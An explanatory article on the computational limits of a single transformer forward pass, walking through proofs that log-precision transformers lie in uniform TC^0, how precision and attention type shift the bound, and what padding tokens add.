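# TC^0 circuit limits and what a transformer can compute in one forward pass

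## Circuits, complexity classes and what one forward pass computes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models, predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) by sending the text through a stack of layers. One run through the stack, from the input tokens to a probability for each possible next token, is a forward pass. The number of layers is the same for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of a hundred thousand, and theoretical computer scientists have derived from this a limit on what one forward pass can compute. They state the limit in terms of TC^0, a class of problems from the study of Boolean circuits.

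In a shell-game problem, a prompt describes five cups in a row with a ball under the first, then lists several thousand moves, such as swapping cups 2 and 5, then cups 1 and 2. The model has to name the ball's final position with the first token it outputs. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time, taking as many sequential steps as there are swaps. An 80-layer model applies only 80 layers in sequence before it outputs that token, however long the list is. The task may still be possible, because some calculations that look serial can be done in parallel. With only two cups, for example, the ball ends in the other position exactly when the number of swaps is odd, and the swaps can be counted in any order. Determining which tasks have such a shortcut requires an exact description of the forward pass and a theory of parallel computation to compare it with.

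### The forward pass

Current chat models are decoders, transformers in which each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write the decoder's forward pass as a seven-line algorithm. It first embeds each token by looking up a vector of d numbers in a learned table and adding a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the prompt. Each layer then applies attention, followed by a feed-forward block.

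In attention, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position i into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score of position j for position i, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define it, is

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function makes these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

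$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

Position i receives the weighted average $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j} v_j$, which the layer multiplies by one more matrix and adds to the vector already there. A layer usually runs several such attention heads side by side and sums their results. Attention is the only step in the pass that moves information between positions. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It computes $W_2 \max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$ from the position's vector x, and the layer adds the result to x.

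After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Deployed systems often draw the next token at random from this distribution, but the computation before the draw is deterministic. In the theory, the model's answer is the most probable token.

A transformer layer can update all n positions in parallel, because each position's new vector depends only on vectors from the layer below. A longer prompt adds positions and lengthens the averages that attention computes, so the total work grows roughly with the square of n, but the number of layers stays fixed. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that n is not a parameter of the transformer. The same weights apply to inputs of any length, much as one finite automaton can process strings of any length, although real products cap the prompt at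 some large value.

The average in attention is a sum over up to n terms. With adders that take two numbers at a time, that sum needs about log n rounds, so the depth of the computation would grow with the prompt. Whether a layer counts as one step therefore depends on which operations can be done in a single step, and circuit complexity uses that choice to distinguish between classes.

### Circuits, families and uniformity

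A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. The inputs are bits, each gate computes one bit from the bits on its incoming wires, and one gate supplies the output. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from any input to the output. The fan-in of a gate is how many wires enter it. Size corresponds to the amount of hardware, and depth corresponds to running time when all gates at the same level work simultaneously.

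A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem defined for inputs of every length needs a circuit family, with one circuit $C_n$ for each length n. Size and depth are then functions of n. Tokens can be encoded as bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, which lengthens the input by only a constant factor.

The definition of a family lets each $C_n$ be unrelated to the others, so a family can solve problems that no program can. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example, which starts with a set of whole numbers whose membership no program can decide. If n is in the set, $C_n$ is a single AND gate over all its inputs; otherwise, $C_n$ always outputs 0. This family recognizes exactly the all-ones strings whose length is in the set. No program can do the same, because it would have to work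 out which lengths are in the set, and the family already has that information built into the choice of circuits.

A uniform family closes the loophole by requiring one simple program to produce the circuit for every n. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) require a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that writes out $C_n$ using memory proportional to log n. A stricter convention requires a machine that computes requested details of single gates and wires in time proportional to log n. Uniformity matters here because only uniform circuit classes fit into one ordering with classes that describe ordinary computers, and because a transformer that applies the same weights at every length looks far more like a uniform family than an arbitrary one.

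### The classes and their order

Six complexity classes come up often in work on transformers. In their definitions, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC^0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates, any fan-in for AND and OR | Does the string contain two 1s in a row? |
| TC^0 | The same, with threshold gates added | Are at least half of the bits 1? |
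| NC^1 | Depth proportional to log n, polynomial size, fan-in at most 2 | Is a given Boolean formula, with its values filled in, true? |
| L | An ordinary computer with working memory proportional to log n | Does a path join two points of an undirected graph? |
| NL | The same memory, for a machine that may guess and answers yes if some run of guesses succeeds | Does a path lead from one point to another along one-way links? |
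| P | An ordinary computer with polynomial time | Does a given context-free grammar generate a given string? |

A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, where k is fixed for each gate. Merrill and Sabharwal also allow "at most k" gates, which negate "at least k + 1". AND, OR and NOT are special cases: AND is "at least m" with m inputs, OR is "at least 1", and NOT is "at most 0" with a single input. A majority gate, which outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1, can compute any "at least k" function if some of its inputs are constants. For example, it can test for at least 3 ones among 4 bits if it also receives two constant zeros, because 3 is half of 6. Adding a NOT gate after it turns "at least k + 1" into "at most k", so majority and NOT gates are enough to build every threshold gate.

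The classes form a chain:

AC^0 ⊊ TC^0 ⊆ NC^1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

The sign ⊆ leaves open whether two classes are equal, and ⊊ rules equality out. Two-input gates can count the ones among m bits in depth proportional to log m. Replacing a constant number of threshold levels with such counters therefore keeps the depth logarithmic, so TC^0 lies in NC^1. A computer can evaluate a circuit of logarithmic depth by walking through it and storing little more than its current path, which takes about one bit per level, so uniform NC^1 lies in L. NL contains L because a machine that is allowed to guess doesn't have to. A machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible states, so a polynomial-time search can check every state its guesses could lead to, which puts NL inside P.

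Mathematicians have proved strictness only for the first inclusion in the chain. Kolaitis and Sengupta list even the question of whether TC^0 equals P as open, although hardly anyone expects the two to be equal. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of TC^0 from NC^1 as widely believed but unproven. In autumn 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), but that theorem concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers and separates none of the six classes above. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

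### Parity from threshold gates

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. It is equivalent to the two-cup shell game, with 1 for "swap" and 0 for "leave the cups alone". It also illustrates what threshold gates add.

For four bits, the circuit has a row of four gates, each connected to all four inputs. The gates test whether the number of ones is at least 1, at most 1, at least 3 and at most 3, respectively. Since "at most 1" is the negation of "at least 2" and "at most 3" is the negation of "at least 4", the row has one test of "at least k ones" for each k from 1 to 4, with the tests for 2 and 4 negated.

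| Ones in the input | At least 1 | At most 1 | At least 3 | At most 3 | Gates that output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Three of the four first-row gates output 1 when the count is odd, and two do when it is even. A fifth gate, which outputs 1 when at least three of these four do, therefore computes the parity. The circuit has depth 2 and doesn't process the bits in order. The same pattern works for any even number of bits n, with n gates in the first row and one on top, and an odd n can be padded with a zero. The circuit for a million bits has 1,000,001 gates and still has depth 2.

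AND, OR and NOT gates cannot match this at any constant depth. With one level of ANDs feeding an OR, the circuit has to list every odd pattern separately, which means 8 patterns for four bits and $2^{99}$ for a hundred. Adding a fixed number of levels reduces the size, but not to a polynomial. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved this in 1984, and *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) cites the result as a classic. The proof sets most of the input bits at random. A single 0 fixes the output of an AND gate and a single 1 fixes the output of an OR gate, so large gates tend to become constant, and a small circuit of constant depth soon reduces to something trivial. Parity does not, because flipping any bit that remains free still flips the answer.

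Two-input gates can compute parity if the depth may grow with log n. The circuit is a tree that computes the parity of neighboring pairs, then combines those results in pairs, and so on, which puts it in NC^1. Threshold gates need only two levels because one gate can combine all n inputs, much as an average in attention combines all positions.

### From a next token to a yes-or-no problem

Circuit classes contain yes-or-no problems, whereas a forward pass produces a distribution over tokens. Li and colleagues connect the two by defining a problem as a function from a sequence of tokens to one answer token. If the answer is always 0 or 1, the function is a decision problem, which complexity theorists also call a language, meaning the set of inputs for which the answer is 1. The shell game has five possible answers, so it splits into five decision problems, one for each cup the ball might be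 under. Five circuits can solve these in parallel without adding depth. Similarly, an arbitrary next token splits into the 17 bits of its vocabulary index, each of which is a yes-or-no function of the prompt.

Merrill and Sabharwal treat next-word prediction as classification with many classes. In this setting, they proved that a transformer whose numbers have on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length, can solve only problems in uniform TC^0. They note that their setup no longer applies once a decoder conditions on its own earlier outputs.

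To "solve" a problem, in that theorem, means to give the right answer on every input of every length. The unlimited length is an idealization, but a necessary one, because if prompts had a maximum length, every language would be finite and most of the distinctions between complexity classes would vanish.

### Reductions and completeness

Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. To reduce parity to the five-cup game, we replace every 1 with "swap cups 1 and 2" and every 0 with "leave the cups alone", then ask whether the ball, which started under cup 1, ends under cup 2. Any circuit for the five-cup game therefore yields a circuit for parity. Since AC^0 circuits cannot compute parity, they cannot solve the five-cup game either, and this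 conclusion does not depend on any conjecture.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The reduction has to be weak compared with the classes in question, or it could solve the problem itself. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) defines completeness for NC^1 by reductions that AC^0 circuits can carry out. If a problem complete for NC^1 in this sense had a TC^0 circuit family, any problem in NC^1 could be solved by applying its AC^0 reduction and then that family. The combined circuit would still have constant depth, so all of NC^1 would lie in TC^0.

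The five-cup game is a form of the S5 word problem, which asks for the result of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Strobl and colleagues list this problem as complete for NC^1, so a parallel shortcut like the one for two cups would make TC^0 equal to NC^1.

Deciding whether a path connects two points in an undirected graph is complete for L, and L contains uniform TC^0. Merrill and Sabharwal observe that any problem a log-precision transformer can solve in one forward pass is therefore no harder than this graph problem, however many parameters the model has.

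## How a transformer becomes a constant-depth threshold circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that log-precision transformers stay inside TC^0 by building, for any given transformer and prompt length n, a threshold circuit that gives the same answer as the transformer on every prompt of that length. The circuit's size grows polynomially with n, but its depth depends only on the transformer's number of layers. The circuit is built from lookup tables, which handle the steps that involve a few values at a time, and adders, which compute the sums over positions in attention.

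The main assumption is that, for some constant c, every value in the network fits in c log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. With c = 2, that is 20 bits for a prompt of 1,024 tokens and 22 bits for one twice as long. This is enough to store one or a few positions in the prompt, but not a copy of the whole prompt. The formal definition applies the limit to the entire vector at a position, not to each number in it.

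Merrill and Sabharwal place few other restrictions on the transformer. A function s gives the unnormalized attention weight between two positions, which in a standard transformer is the exponential of their score. Another function, f, turns the outputs of the attention heads into the position's next vector. It covers the feed-forward block, layer normalization (which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread) and the additions to the old vector. Both s and f can be any functions on vectors of this size, so the proof covers softmax and any other way of weighting positions. The upper bound therefore applies to real transformers, which are a special case.

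### A lookup table of depth 3

A depth-3 circuit can compute any function of k bits by listing all $2^k$ possible inputs. Take the function that adds two bits x and y and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. The first layer has NOT gates that negate x and y. The second layer has one AND gate for each input pattern, which outputs 1 only on that pattern; the gate for 01 computes "NOT x AND y". The third layer has one OR gate for each output bit, connected to the AND gates for the patterns on which that bit should be 1. The sum bit's OR gate is connected to the gates for 01 and 10, and the carry bit's to the gate for 11.

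The cost is in the number of AND gates, which doubles with each extra input bit. For an input of c log n bits it is

$$2^{c \log n} = n^c$$

which is polynomial in n. The whole table, for a function with r output bits, has at most $n^c + c \log n + r$ gates. If the vectors instead had a number of bits proportional to n, the table would be exponentially large and the proof would fail at this step. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the lemma from Hao, Angluin and Frank's *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022).

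### Adding n numbers in constant depth

The n terms of the sum in attention have cn log n bits in total, so a lookup table for the sum would need $2^{cn \log n}$ rows, which is too many. Threshold gates can add the terms directly instead.

Suppose first that the terms are whole numbers of at most log n bits, so each is smaller than n. The circuit connects the bit worth 1 to one wire, the bit worth 2 to two wires, the bit worth 4 to four wires, and so on. The number 6, which is 110 in binary, then puts a 1 on 4 + 2 = 6 wires. The sum of all the terms is therefore the number of wires that carry a 1, and there are fewer than $n^2$ wires in total. For each k, a threshold gate tests whether at least k wires carry a 1. The sum is the only k for which this test succeeds and the test for k + 1 fails. A level of OR gates then converts it to binary.

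For longer numbers, the circuit cuts each one into blocks of $\log n$ bits and adds the blocks at each position separately. Each total is less than $n^2$, so it fits in $2 \log n$ bits and extends into only the next block. The totals for even-numbered blocks therefore don't overlap and together form one long number. The totals for odd-numbered blocks form another, which leaves two numbers to add. A carry reaches a bit position exactly when some lower position has a 1 in both numbers and every position in between has a 1 in at least one of them. AND and OR gates can check all the possible starting points at once, so the circuit doesn't have to compute the carries one bit at a time.

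Transformers work with floating-point numbers, which Merrill and Sabharwal write as $m \cdot 2^e$, with half of the p bits for m and half for e. To add these numbers, a circuit multiplies every term by the same power of two to make it an integer, adds the integers exactly, and rounds the result to p bits. Since e has only $\frac{c}{2}\log n$ bits, the integers have polynomially many bits, which the adder can handle. The rounding is necessary because a sum can need many more bits than its terms. For example, $2^r$ and 1 are both short as floats, but $2^r + 1$ needs an m of r + 1 bits. Rounding changes a value by a factor within $1 \pm 2^{2-p/2}$, which is a change of at most about 0.006% for 32-bit numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal write this rounded sum as ⊕ and the depth of its circuit as $d_\oplus$.

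### Stacking the layers

The circuit for a whole transformer follows the forward pass step by step.

| Step | Part | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Turn each token and its position into a vector (once, before the layers) | Lookup table | 3 |
| Compute the weight $s(h_i, h_j)$ for each pair of positions | Lookup table | 3 |
| Add up the weights for position i to get the total $Z_i$ | Adder | $d_\oplus$ |
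| Multiply each vector $h_j$ by its share $s(h_i, h_j)/Z_i$ | Lookup table | 3 |
| Add up the weighted vectors | Adder | $d_\oplus$ |
| Apply f to the heads' outputs and the old vector | Lookup table | 3 |

All positions and all attention heads can use their own copies of these parts at the same time, which adds to the circuit's size but not to its depth. Each layer contributes three tables and two adders, so the total depth is

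$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

where d is the number of transformer layers and the leading 3 is for the embedding. A 96-layer model gives $3 + 96 \cdot 9 + 96 \cdot 2d_\oplus = 867 + 192d_\oplus$. Merrill and Sabharwal do not put a number on $d_\oplus$; if the adder had depth 10, the whole circuit would have depth 2,787 for prompts of any length.

### How large the tables are

The size bound is much weaker than the depth bound. A table has $n^c$ rows if the vector fits in $c \log n$ bits, but a real model's vector contains thousands of numbers. If each of $m$ numbers takes $c \log n$ bits, a block that reads all of them has $mc \log n$ input bits, so its table has about $n^{mc}$ rows.

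With n = 1,024 and c = 1, each number has 10 bits. A table that takes two numbers as input has $2^{20}$ rows, about a million. For three numbers it has about a billion, and for ten it has $2^{100}$, roughly $10^{30}$.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 96-layer model from 2020, accepted up to 2,048 tokens and had 12,288 numbers in each vector. At 16 bits per number, a vector has 196,608 bits, so a table that takes one vector as input has $2^{196{,}608}$ rows, a number with more than 59,000 digits. For a prompt of length $n = 2{,}048$, this is about $n^{17{,}873}$. The table for s takes two vectors, which doubles the exponent. The size still counts as polynomial because the exponent depends on the model and stays the same as the prompt grows. But nobody could build such a circuit, and the bound on its size isn't useful for a model this wide.

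The theorem can do without these enormous tables. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2023) replaces them with circuits for the arithmetic that a transformer performs. To multiply a vector by a weight matrix, for example, the circuit computes all the products in parallel and then adds up each row. A matrix with 12,288 rows and columns needs about 151 million multipliers, one for each weight, and 12,288 adders. Layer normalization uses circuits for division and square roots, and the exponential in softmax uses multiplication and a shift of the binary digits. The size is now polynomial in both n and the width of the model. The depth is still constant but no longer 3, so the formula above applies only to the version with lookup tables.

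### One program for every length

So far the proof gives a circuit for each n, but not a uniform family. To make the family uniform, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a program that prints the circuit for any n using memory proportional to log n. To print a lookup table, the program counts through all $n^c$ input patterns, which takes a counter of only c log n bits, and prints an AND gate for each. Then, for each output bit, it goes through the patterns again, computes the function on each one, and prints a wire wherever that output bit is 1. This works only if the program can compute s and f in that little memory, so Merrill and Sabharwal add this as a condition. The non-uniform version doesn't need the condition and holds even if no program can compute s or f.

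The program must also connect the parts correctly without storing what it has already printed, so it pads circuits of the same kind with unused gates until they are all the same size. It can then calculate any gate's number in the printed list from the gate's layer, position and head, using only a few counters. The uniform circuit has the same depth as before.

The paper on logic meets the stricter convention, in which a machine looks up individual gates and wires. Merrill and Sabharwal pad every component to the same power-of-two size, so the machine can find which component a gate belongs to by shifting bits. The stricter convention is useful because Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in 1990 that families of constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits that meet it recognize exactly the languages that first-order logic with majority quantifiers can define.

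A formula in this logic describes a string by its positions. The expression a(i) means that position i contains the letter a. The quantifier ∃i means "for some position i", ∀i means "for every position i", and the majority quantifier Mi means "for at least half of the positions i". Formulas can also compare positions and read the binary digits of a position's number. Merrill and Sabharwal give this example for strings made of the letters a and b:

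$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{M}j.\,b(j) \;\wedge\; \neg\exists k,\ell.\,\big(a(k) \wedge b(\ell) \wedge \ell < k\big)$$

The formula requires at least half of the positions to contain an a and at least half to contain a b, so there must be equally many of each. Its last part rules out any b before an a. The formula therefore describes strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It is true of aaaabbbb but false of aaabbbbb, which has only three a's in eight positions, and of baaaabbb, which has four of each letter but starts with a b.

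Such a formula translates into a circuit. The quantifier ∃ becomes an OR gate over the n positions, ∀ becomes an AND gate, and M becomes a majority gate. A formula has a fixed number of quantifiers, so the depth is constant, and each nested quantifier multiplies the number of gates by at most n. Every log-precision transformer with fixed weights has a single formula that gives the same yes-or-no answers on inputs of all lengths. This result also holds for transformers that mask later positions, as decoders do.

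The translation goes in one direction only. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many formulas have no equivalent transformer, and they describe an exact logical characterization as an open problem. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* gives a partial converse. A transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt contains a description of the circuit along with its input. Each gate appears in the prompt as a token followed by pointers to the gates that feed it. In one layer, every pointer retrieves the value of the gate it refers to. In the next, each gate averages the values of its pointers, which gives the fraction of its inputs that are 1, and compares this fraction with its threshold.

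### Earlier proofs with simpler attention

The lookup-table argument grew out of work on simplified transformers. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proofs of limits on attention. The strongest of them concern hard attention, in which each head copies only the vector at the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the input tokens in the right way can draw the heads' attention to those tokens. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining tokens, however long the input is. Since flipping any single bit changes the parity of a string, these transformers cannot compute parity. The same method shows that they cannot check whether brackets match.

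Hao and colleagues placed all hard-attention transformers in AC^0. With hard attention, each new vector contains at most the information in the old vector at its position plus one copied vector per head. A layer with H heads therefore multiplies the number of bits by at most H + 1, so the total stays proportional to log n and the lookup tables have polynomial size. The circuit never has to sum over n positions. It finds the highest score by comparing all pairs of scores, which takes only AND, OR and NOT gates.

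Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, studied saturated attention, in which a head averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. A head that gives every position the same score outputs the fraction of 1s in a string, and comparing this with one half solves the majority problem, which is outside AC^0. They proved that saturated transformers with floating-point numbers are in TC^0. Their method did not extend to softmax, because they had no guarantee that the exponential of a number with few bits also has few bits. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* removes this obstacle by assuming that every result is rounded to c log n bits.

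A saturated transformer that uses exact fractions can recognize any language, as a construction from the same paper shows. The embedding gives a 1 at position i the value $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the i-th prime, and a 0 the value 0. If the 1s are at positions 1 and 3, the sum is 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10, and the prime factors of 10, which are 2 and 5, reveal both positions. The sum therefore encodes the entire prompt, and any function may process it, even one that no program can compute. Floating-point numbers prevent this because their denominators are powers of two. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith consider the construction unrealistic and use it to show why some restriction on the numbers or the functions is necessary.

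### The bound with exact arithmetic

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) largely rules out the possibility that the TC^0 bound is merely a product of rounding. It restricts the feed-forward functions instead of the numbers, allowing only ordinary blocks with fixed weights. These cannot decode a prompt from prime factors and then run an arbitrary function on it. Under this condition, transformers with saturated attention, rational weights and no layer normalization stay in TC^0 even when they compute with exact fractions. The result holds for DLOGTIME uniformity, the stricter kind.

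Exact fractions get long. Each sum over n positions can multiply the number of bits by n, so an L-layer transformer whose position embeddings have p bits needs on the order of $pn^L$ bits per value. For 96 layers this is another polynomial with an absurd exponent. Lookup tables are of no use for inputs this long, since a table's size is exponential in the number of input bits, so Chiang relies on circuits for arithmetic throughout. To add the fractions $a_1/b_1, \ldots, a_n/b_n$, a circuit can use the common denominator $B = b_1 b_2 \cdots b_n$:

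$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i}{b_i} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \, (B / b_i)}{B}$$

This requires multiplying n long numbers together and doing a division for each term. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that uniform threshold circuits can do both in constant depth, even though both look serial. Chiang's proof depends on that result.

Division is also as hard as anything a transformer can do in one pass. It is complete for the majority logic, and Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the answer of any log-precision transformer equals one binary digit of a quotient a/b. Simple first-order formulas define a, b and the digit's position from the prompt.

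Softmax needs different treatment because exponentials are generally irrational. Chiang allows floating-point numbers with any polynomial number of bits, instead of c log n, and computes exponentials and square roots from the first terms of their power series. Adding these numbers also takes a new argument, because an exponent with polynomially many bits can be exponentially large, and converting every term to an integer would produce integers that are too long. Chiang's circuit instead groups terms with similar exponents and adds each group exactly. The groups differ so much in magnitude that only the largest total, and sometimes the sign of the second largest, affects the rounded result.

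Chiang also proves a version of the bound for softmax transformers that compute with exact real numbers. Suppose the transformer answers yes when its output is above 0 and no when it is below. If the output on every input of length n is at least $2^{-n^k}$ away from 0, for some fixed k, the language it recognizes is in TC^0. An exact softmax transformer could therefore recognize a language outside TC^0 only by basing some answers on outputs even closer to 0. For k = 1 and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the output would have to be within about $10^{-301}$ of 0. Chiang acknowledges that these levels of precision are far beyond practical computation, but the results show that more accurate arithmetic would not remove the limit.

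### Why transformers can also be Turing-complete

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. This does not contradict the TC^0 limit, because the proof rests on different assumptions. It assumes rational numbers of unlimited precision, and it lets the decoder produce any number of output vectors before accepting a string, with each vector becoming part of the input for the next step. The number of steps has no limit in terms of n. Simulating a Turing machine requires this, since the machine can run for far longer than the length of its input.

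Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers a single forward pass with log precision and no outputs fed back in, so the two results describe different machines and both are correct. Hahn had already identified the unlimited steps as the crucial difference from proofs about language recognition, in which the input length bounds the amount of computation. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also traces the field's conflicting results to different abstractions of the transformer. Terminology adds to the confusion, since Pérez's group and Hahn use "hard attention" differently. Strobl and colleagues note that Hahn means copying from one position, while Pérez's group means averaging over tied positions.

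Chiang proved the bound with exact fractions for that averaging rule. Pérez and colleagues use a slightly different score function, with a nonlinear step after the dot product, but the comparison suggests that their result depends more on feeding outputs back in than on unlimited precision. Even with unlimited precision, a standard transformer with this kind of attention stays within TC^0 in a single pass. To simulate an arbitrary Turing machine, it also has to feed its outputs back in and keep running.

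## How precision, attention type and padding change the bound

More accurate arithmetic leaves a forward pass within TC^0, as Chiang showed, but coarser arithmetic lowers the bound. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve only problems in AC^0 if the number of bits in each of its numbers stays constant as the prompt grows, even if its width grows polynomially with the prompt's length. Such a transformer cannot compute the parity of a long string of input bits or tell whether most of them are 1.

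### Constant precision

To average over n positions, a head must give each one a weight of 1/n. With eight bits after the binary point, the smallest positive number is 1/256, so at 512 positions or more the correct weight rounds to 0. Rounding also limits addition. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has eight significant binary digits and can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. A running total of 1s therefore stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Li and colleagues point out that Llama 2, a Meta model that uses BF16 and accepts 4,096 tokens, cannot average evenly over 257 of them.

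The proof of the AC^0 bound treats the running total as the state of a finite automaton. The possible states are the representable numbers, and adding a term moves the automaton from one state to another. Rounded addition preserves order: if x is at least x′, then x + y still rounds to at least as much as x′ + y. Therefore, no sequence of additions can swap two totals, which a parity counter must do each time it reads a 1. Repeatedly adding the same sequence of terms can't make the total cycle among different values either, and AC^0 circuits can simulate any automaton without such cycles.

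The argument depends on how the arithmetic handles overflow. Li and colleagues assume clamped totals, which stop at the largest representable number. If a total wrapped around to 0 instead, addition would no longer preserve order, and the last bit of the total would give the parity. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, note that wraparound addition is outside AC^0. It moves the transformer's upper bound to ACC^0, which adds gates that count modulo a fixed number. London and Kanade consider clamped totals the better approximation of real low-precision networks, which often clip outliers.

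Without position vectors, constant-precision transformers can do much less than AC^0 allows. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, showed that when each position attends only to strictly earlier ones, these transformers recognize exactly the languages definable in a temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". Equivalently, these are the languages recognized by finite automata that never return to a state they have left. This rules out parity. It also rules out checking brackets with a fixed limit on nesting, because even on `()()` the automaton has to return to its "nothing open" state after every pair.

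In the arithmetic that Li and Cotterell use, softmax can give nonzero weight to only a bounded number of positions. Even checking whether an a occurred earlier then takes two layers, because a head that averages over all earlier a's outputs 0 once there are too many. Suppose that a head can cover only one position and the input is abaab:

| | a | b | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head: is there an earlier a? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
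| Mark: an a where the first head outputs 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head: is there an earlier mark? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one head outputs 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head is wrong at the last two positions, and the second head corrects it. The second head never has too many positions to cover, because once the first head starts to fail, no more marks appear.

### Attention to a single position

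Hao and colleagues' AC^0 bound applies to heads that copy from one position and can attend in both directions. According to one of the seven theories compared in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), transformers whose heads are masked to attend only to earlier positions recognize exactly the star-free languages. These are the languages a finite automaton can recognize without counting in cycles, and they form a strict subclass of AC^0.

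Brackets with limited nesting are star-free. Attention to a single position is therefore more powerful than softmax at constant precision, at least without position vectors. This is because the tie-breaking rule lets a head pick the most recent matching token instead of blending all of them.

### Logarithmic precision

With bit precision proportional to log n, a transformer can represent both a count up to n and a weight of 1/n. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this as the common choice, partly because constant precision makes it harder to tell transformer variants apart. At this precision, the upper bound is TC^0.

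The circuits in the previous section add all the terms exactly and round once. This leaves a gap, because computers usually round after each addition. Li and colleagues proved the TC^0 bound with rounding after every addition for fixed-point numbers, but left the floating-point case open. Their automaton argument doesn't extend to log precision, because the depth of its circuits depends on the number of representable values, which grows with the length of the prompt.

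Rounding could in principle make a model more powerful. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* argues that this is unlikely in practice, because developers routinely train language models at higher precision and then convert them to lower precision without a catastrophic loss of accuracy.

### What padding tokens add

A transformer whose upper bound is TC^0 may not be able to solve every problem in TC^0. A threshold circuit may have n³ gates or more, but a transformer of modest width has only n positions to store intermediate results. Padding tokens, also called pause tokens, are meaningless tokens added to the prompt to provide more positions. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with polynomially many padding tokens recognize exactly the languages in uniform TC^0. These transformers use averaging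 hard attention, also called saturated attention.

The proof uses the logic with majority quantifiers that defines TC^0. For a formula with k variables, the transformer gets $n^k$ padding tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Take the condition that some b comes before some a, which has two variables, k for the a's position and ℓ for the b's:

$$\exists k\,\exists \ell.\,\big(a(k) \wedge b(\ell) \wedge \ell < k\big)$$

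For the input abab, with positions numbered from 0 to 3, there are 16 padding tokens. Token v computes its assignment from its number, as k = v mod 4 and ℓ = ⌊v/4⌋, so token 6 stands for k = 2 and ℓ = 1. Attention heads retrieve the letters at positions 2 and 1, which are a and b, and the feed-forward block checks that 1 < 2. The condition in the brackets is therefore true for token 6.

To evaluate "for some ℓ", each token averages the results of the n tokens that share its value of k. For k = 2 these are tokens 2, 6, 10 and 14, and only token 6 has a true result, so the average is 1/4. This is above the "for some" threshold of 1/(2n), which is 1/8 here, so the result is true. The threshold is 1 − 1/(2n) for "for every" and 1/2 for a majority quantifier. Another layer handles "for some k" in the same way. The number of layers depends on the formula's nesting depth, which doesn't change with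 the length of the prompt.

A formula with three variables needs a billion padding tokens for a 1,000-token prompt, although fewer may be enough for particular problems.

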